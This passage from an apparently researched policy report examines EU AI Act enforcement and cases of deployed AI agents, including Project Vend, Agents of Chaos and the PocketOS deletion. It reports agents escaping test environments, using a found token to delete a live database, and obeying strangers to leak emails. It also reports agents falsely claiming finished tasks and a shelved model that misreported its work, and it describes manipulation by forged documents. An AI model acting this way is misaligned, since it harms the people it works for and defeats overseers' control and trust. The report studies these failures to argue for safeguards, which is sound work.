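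The first real test came from two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests asking, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

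*Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the current rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Lawyers cited by Constantin are less sure, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If an agent escapes during such a test, the company may not have breached the Act, however much damage the agent does.

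The exemption is a serious obstacle, but it protects the developer only until it releases the model. The company then has to assess the risk of losing control of the model, and the code requires it to consider earlier incidents and near misses, including those with similar models. The AI Office can therefore ask what the company learned from the escape. If the company only ever uses the model internally, the Commission's position is much weaker.

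In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These are sensible questions for a regulator trying to understand agents. But as of early December, the AI Office appears not to have fined anyone or restricted a model, so companies still don't know what it would treat as a breach of the duty to manage systemic risk.

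*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. An investigation could therefore take years, and because models change every few months, a fine might concern a model that the company had long since withdrawn.

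The AI Office may also lack the people to check what companies tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. If 10 providers each sent two full Model Reports a year, and the 36 staff each worked 45 weeks a year and spent four-fifths of their time on other work, such as incidents, new tests and the companies' replies, they would have about 16 person-weeks per report. A single outside evaluation could use a quarter of that if it took one person 20 business days.

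## What happened when agents were deployed

The Model Report that the AI Office reads describes a model that few customers have used yet. Several companies and researchers have published accounts of what agents did later, at work or in realistic trials. Some of these cases went badly in ways that the older compliance tools would have missed, but in others an older tool worked.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

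The simplest case is a shop, because its agent had only one job. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent's purpose was stated about as clearly as a vendor could state it. The agent was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

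Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the shop with Anthropic, had already tested models on a simulated vending business. The office shop tested whether those results carried over to real customers. The agent could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout, while Andon's staff restocked the fridge.

The agent quickly found suppliers for a Dutch chocolate milk and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When somebody offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

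The agent also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. At that discount, the shop loses money on any item marked up by less than a third (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). After an employee questioned the discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

A simple limit would have prevented most of these losses. If the checkout software had refused any price below cost, customers could not have talked the agent into selling them cubes at a loss.

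One episode was much harder to foresee. On 31 March 2025 the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. A tester who tried the agent for an afternoon would probably have seen nothing odd.

### The second run

Anthropic published the follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), in December. The company had switched to newer models and given the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. The agent now had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

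Anthropic counts the compulsory look-up among the changes that helped most. It is less sure that adding a second agent as the shop's "CEO" helped. Discounts fell by about 80% afterwards, but refunds tripled. The CEO agent also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the CEO agent, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A hospital that wants one agent to supervise another should at least try running the supervisor on a different model.

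Some of the improvement came about because the customers, who were Anthropic employees, had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which made the later test easier. This wouldn't happen with the nurse classifier, because its accuracy doesn't depend on how interested applicants are in it.

The agent still made mistakes on matters that had little to do with selling snacks. It was willing to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered in January, a kind of contract that a 1958 American law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. In both cases the agent backed down after a colleague pointed out the problem. Human review worked, but only because someone in the conversation knew the law on onion contracts.

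The job offer also shows that giving an agent a narrow purpose does little to restrict it. Anthropic had set the agent up to run a shop, but it began negotiating terms of employment, and employment is one of the sensitive areas on the AI Act's list. Nobody had asked it to hire anyone, unlike the hospital's office agent, which got into recruitment because a manager asked it to.

### The shop at the Wall Street Journal

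Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern looked after the machine there for three weeks in late 2025 and describes the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

The newsroom began with the old version of the agent, which followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One persuaded it to hold a giveaway after more than 140 messages. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and the agent set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

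Gardhouse and colleagues attribute these losses to the improved system, which included a CEO agent. In Stern's account, the losses came in the first week, before the newsroom had either the newer model or the CEO agent. The difference matters because the old version had already lost money at Anthropic, so it is unsurprising that it lost more among journalists.

The improved version is a better test of whether success in one office carries over to another. For a while it refused price cuts and special orders. Then a reporter produced a forged document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to these, the board had suspended the CEO agent's powers and halted all sales for profit. Both agents accepted this, and everything was free again. Stern gives no separate loss for this version, so the evidence of its failure is a description of events rather than a figure.

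The product and purpose were the same in both offices, but the customers were different. Anthropic could have tested every item in the fridge at every price without learning how the agent would treat forged minutes.

The reporters were trying to make the agent fail, and most customers don't forge documents, so the trial can't show how often the agent would fail with ordinary customers. Anthropic also told Stern that its model had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells, and both companies suspected that the long conversations had overloaded the agent's working memory. Newer models may take longer to fail. But some people who write to an office agent do have something to gain by deceiving it. For example, a nurse who wants a post could attach a forged letter from the personnel department saying that she has already passed the first round.

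A trial with hostile users in the customer's own office would have exposed the weakness before any real launch, and the three weeks in the newsroom were in effect such a trial. A minimum price built into the checkout would have limited the damage. In Anthropic's offices, the CEO agent had ordered a profit margin of at least 50%, but the order was only a message to the other agent, and a more persuasive message could override it.

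*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had led to shops and cafes run by AI by June 2026.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

The shop's agent could do little beyond talking, ordering and setting prices. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with far more access. Its six personal assistants each had an owner, their own computer, an email account and a place in a group chat. They could run commands and edit their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

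The paper describes eleven cases of failure, and the researchers counted at least ten significant security breaches. Several agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. Agents also accepted false identities, wasted computing power, and passed unsafe practices to each other.

In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. A researcher asked one agent to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so after some discussion it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the mail software.

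In another case, a test that included only a direct request for a social security number would have missed a privacy problem. An agent refused when a researcher who wasn't the owner asked for the number in one of the owner's emails. When he asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number, bank details and some medical information.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to help fake an email, for example, and to tamper with data.

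Shapira and colleagues do not estimate how often such failures occur. They argue that, as in other security testing, a single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. That is right, but a buyer cannot conclude from one example how common the failure is. The agents also ran on early software that often broke down, and they had more access than a careful company would allow. Narrower permissions would have made several of these failures impossible.

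The most useful protection would have been a mail system that released messages only to a verified owner, because a display name in a chat doesn't prove who is typing. To catch tasks that the agent wrongly reports as finished, somebody has to check the mailbox instead of relying on the agent's message. The hospital also can't expect the agent to ask for help at the right moment, because in the researchers' view these agents could carry out defined tasks but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

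### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent deleted the company's live database. Jer Crane, the founder, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, the hosting company, gives its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

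The two accounts agree on most of what happened:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the software when a login failed.
2. It searched the computer and found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
3. The token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account.
4. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, apparently on the assumption that this would affect only the test copy.
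5. Railway's interface for programs carried out the deletion at once. On Railway's website, the same action could be undone for 48 hours.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental offices that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild the bookings from payment records and emails. The latest backup he could restore was three months old. Railway later recovered the data from its own disaster backups, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

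PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but they didn't prevent the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of almost anything afterwards. The rule it quoted was also about commands for managing code, not deletions on a hosting service. But Crane is right that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits.

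Documentation didn't help much either. Railway's manual warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, but Crane didn't realize how much that mattered until he needed a backup.

The companies disagree about whether the token could have been restricted. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. On either account, a token that could only manage web addresses would have stopped the agent at step 4. NIST warned of this danger when it wrote about agents and forgotten credentials.

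Human monitoring would not have prevented this deletion, because nobody can react to an alarm and stop an agent within nine seconds. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, and most companies notice within two days that their database is missing. The delay works regardless of the agent's purpose or model, and it doesn't require either company to predict the next mistake.

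The EU's AI Act would have done little for PocketOS. In Nannini and colleagues' table of agents, coding agents are mainly subject to transparency rules, and also to cybersecurity law if their code goes into certain products. Railway could fix the problem most easily, but the Act's main duties don't apply to it because it is the supplier of a tool.

### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025 Amazon had a smaller accident with Kiro, its own coding tool. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt a system that customers used, causing a 13-hour outage. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer in one region in mainland China. Cost Explorer shows companies what they spend on Amazon's cloud.

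Amazon blames "user error", specifically incorrect access settings, and denies that AI was the cause. It says this could have happened with any developer tool, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected its cloud business.

Excessive access is more dangerous with an agent than with an ordinary script, even if the access settings are equally wrong in both cases, because an agent chooses its commands as it goes. Amazon is right that a script with the same access could have deleted the same system, but an engineer could have read the script first and seen the deletion coming.

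The dispute over whether the AI was to blame matters less for compliance than it seems, because Amazon and its critics would both choose the same long-established remedy, review by a colleague. Employees said Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but not in this case. By default, Kiro asks for permission before it acts, but this engineer had broader access than Amazon expected. Amazon has since made review by a colleague compulsory for access to live systems.

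Other reports describe similar incidents in less detail. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which are links that make a folder appear in a second place and can lead a program to delete files it was never meant to touch.

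### A model that failed its release tests

Testing before release has also prevented trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

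Zeff (2026) interviewed OpenAI's head of safety systems for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, which reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

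Both faults resemble the accidents above, in which the mail assistant reported a deletion that hadn't happened and the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it. OpenAI could test for this kind of behaviour without foreseeing that an agent would work on a car rental database. It also didn't need a correct answer for every task, because it could compare the new model with the previous one. The nurse classifier's vendor would check a retrained version in the same way, but OpenAI's test covers behaviour that matters in almost any job.

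The case is strong evidence that a developer can catch some faults in agents before release. It is weaker evidence that legally required approval would work, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and another company could have released a model with the same results. Zeff calls the decision rare. Nobody can tell how much harm the shelved model would have done. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, cheated less than any other in Gray Swan's tests, which is encouraging, but those tests didn't include the shelved model.

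### Freeways and city streets

In November 2026, Fortune reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. The cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

Waymo's system isn't a general-purpose agent, but it acts on its own, and a passenger can't stop and correct every decision. The regulator could still set precise limits on it because the uses of driving are easy to separate. For example, anyone with a map can tell a freeway from a city street. Waymo also runs its own cars, so it can keep all of them off a type of road, and an outsider can check whether it has.

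A regulator would find it much harder to let the office agent write minutes but forbid it to rank applicants, since a request for a ranking may be worded as "sort these by how promising they look". Keeping applications in a system the agent can't open would bring the hospital closer to Waymo's position, because that limits where the agent can work instead of what it can be used for.

The older tools didn't prevent the incident on the freeway, but monitoring revealed it, and the state then withdrew permission for one use while leaving the others in place. The AI Act's authorities would want to do roughly the same with a faulty agent if its uses could be separated as easily.

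### The cases and the tools

| Case | Stated purpose | Tested beforehand | What went wrong | Tool that caught it, or probably would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, first run | Sell products at a profit | Models in a simulated shop | Sales below cost, needless discounts | Minimum price in the checkout |
| Anthropic's shop, second run | The same | The first run | Nearly agreed to an illegal contract | Human review caught it |
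| The shop at the Wall Street Journal | The same | Months of use at Anthropic | Gave everything away, twice | Trial with hostile users; minimum price |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Personal assistance | Very little, as the study was the test | Obeyed strangers, reported unfinished work as done | Narrow permissions; checking the actual result |
| PocketOS | Routine coding in a test copy | No test reported | Deleted the live database | Narrow token; time to undo |
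| Amazon | Software development | No test reported | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt a live system | Second person's approval |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | General use | OpenAI's safety tests | Dishonest reports, unauthorised steps | Testing before release caught it |
| Waymo | Driverless rides | Driving on public roads | Entered a closed section of freeway | Monitoring caught it, and the state restricted one use |

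Limits on what an agent can do would have helped in more of these cases than any other tool. They would have prevented the cheap cube sales, the email leak and the database deletion, without anyone having to predict what users would ask. But such limits work only when someone can express the harm as a forbidden action, so no permission setting would have stopped the agent from claiming to wear a blazer.

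The last column includes neither a purpose statement nor a model card. The shop's excellent purpose statement made no difference. PocketOS might have learned from a model card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model sometimes takes drastic steps, but the company would still have needed to know that the token was stored in a file.

Most of these agents would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties, because selling snacks, managing a private mailbox and writing code aren't on its list of sensitive uses. The Act's rules on human oversight and accuracy wouldn't have applied to the deletion at PocketOS even if it had happened after December 2027.

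### Accidents without a denominator

These cases are a poor guide to how often agents fail. The PocketOS incident became famous because the company's founder wrote an angry post, and Amazon's outage because employees talked to a newspaper. Outsiders rarely hear about it when an agent deletes something and an engineer restores it, or when an agent updates a database correctly every night for a year.

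Public reports of serious deletions don't show how often agents cause them unless we also know how many commands the agents ran that could have deleted important data. Suppose ten serious deletions become public in a year. If coding agents ran a million such commands, the rate is one in 100,000. If they ran ten billion, it is one in a billion. A company whose agents run 100,000 such commands a year should expect a serious deletion every year at the first rate and every 10,000 years at the second.

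The experiments have a different bias. Shapira and colleagues and the Journal's reporters were looking for failures, which made them more likely to find some. Their results can help somebody decide which limits to set, but they are almost no help to an insurer who needs to set a price.

Most of the accounts also come from people or companies with a stake in the matter. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he published his. Railway and Amazon sell the services that failed, and Anthropic sells the model that ran the shop. California's order against Waymo is an official decision, but in most of the other cases no court or regulator appears to have established what happened or who was responsible. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement, made easier by hindsight. A narrower token is an obvious recommendation after the deletion, but PocketOS would have had to spot that risk beforehand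 among all the other things that might go wrong.

Waymo can at least compare its incidents with the miles its cars have driven. Companies that run coding and office agents could likewise count tasks or risky commands, but neither Amazon's statement nor Railway's includes such a figure.
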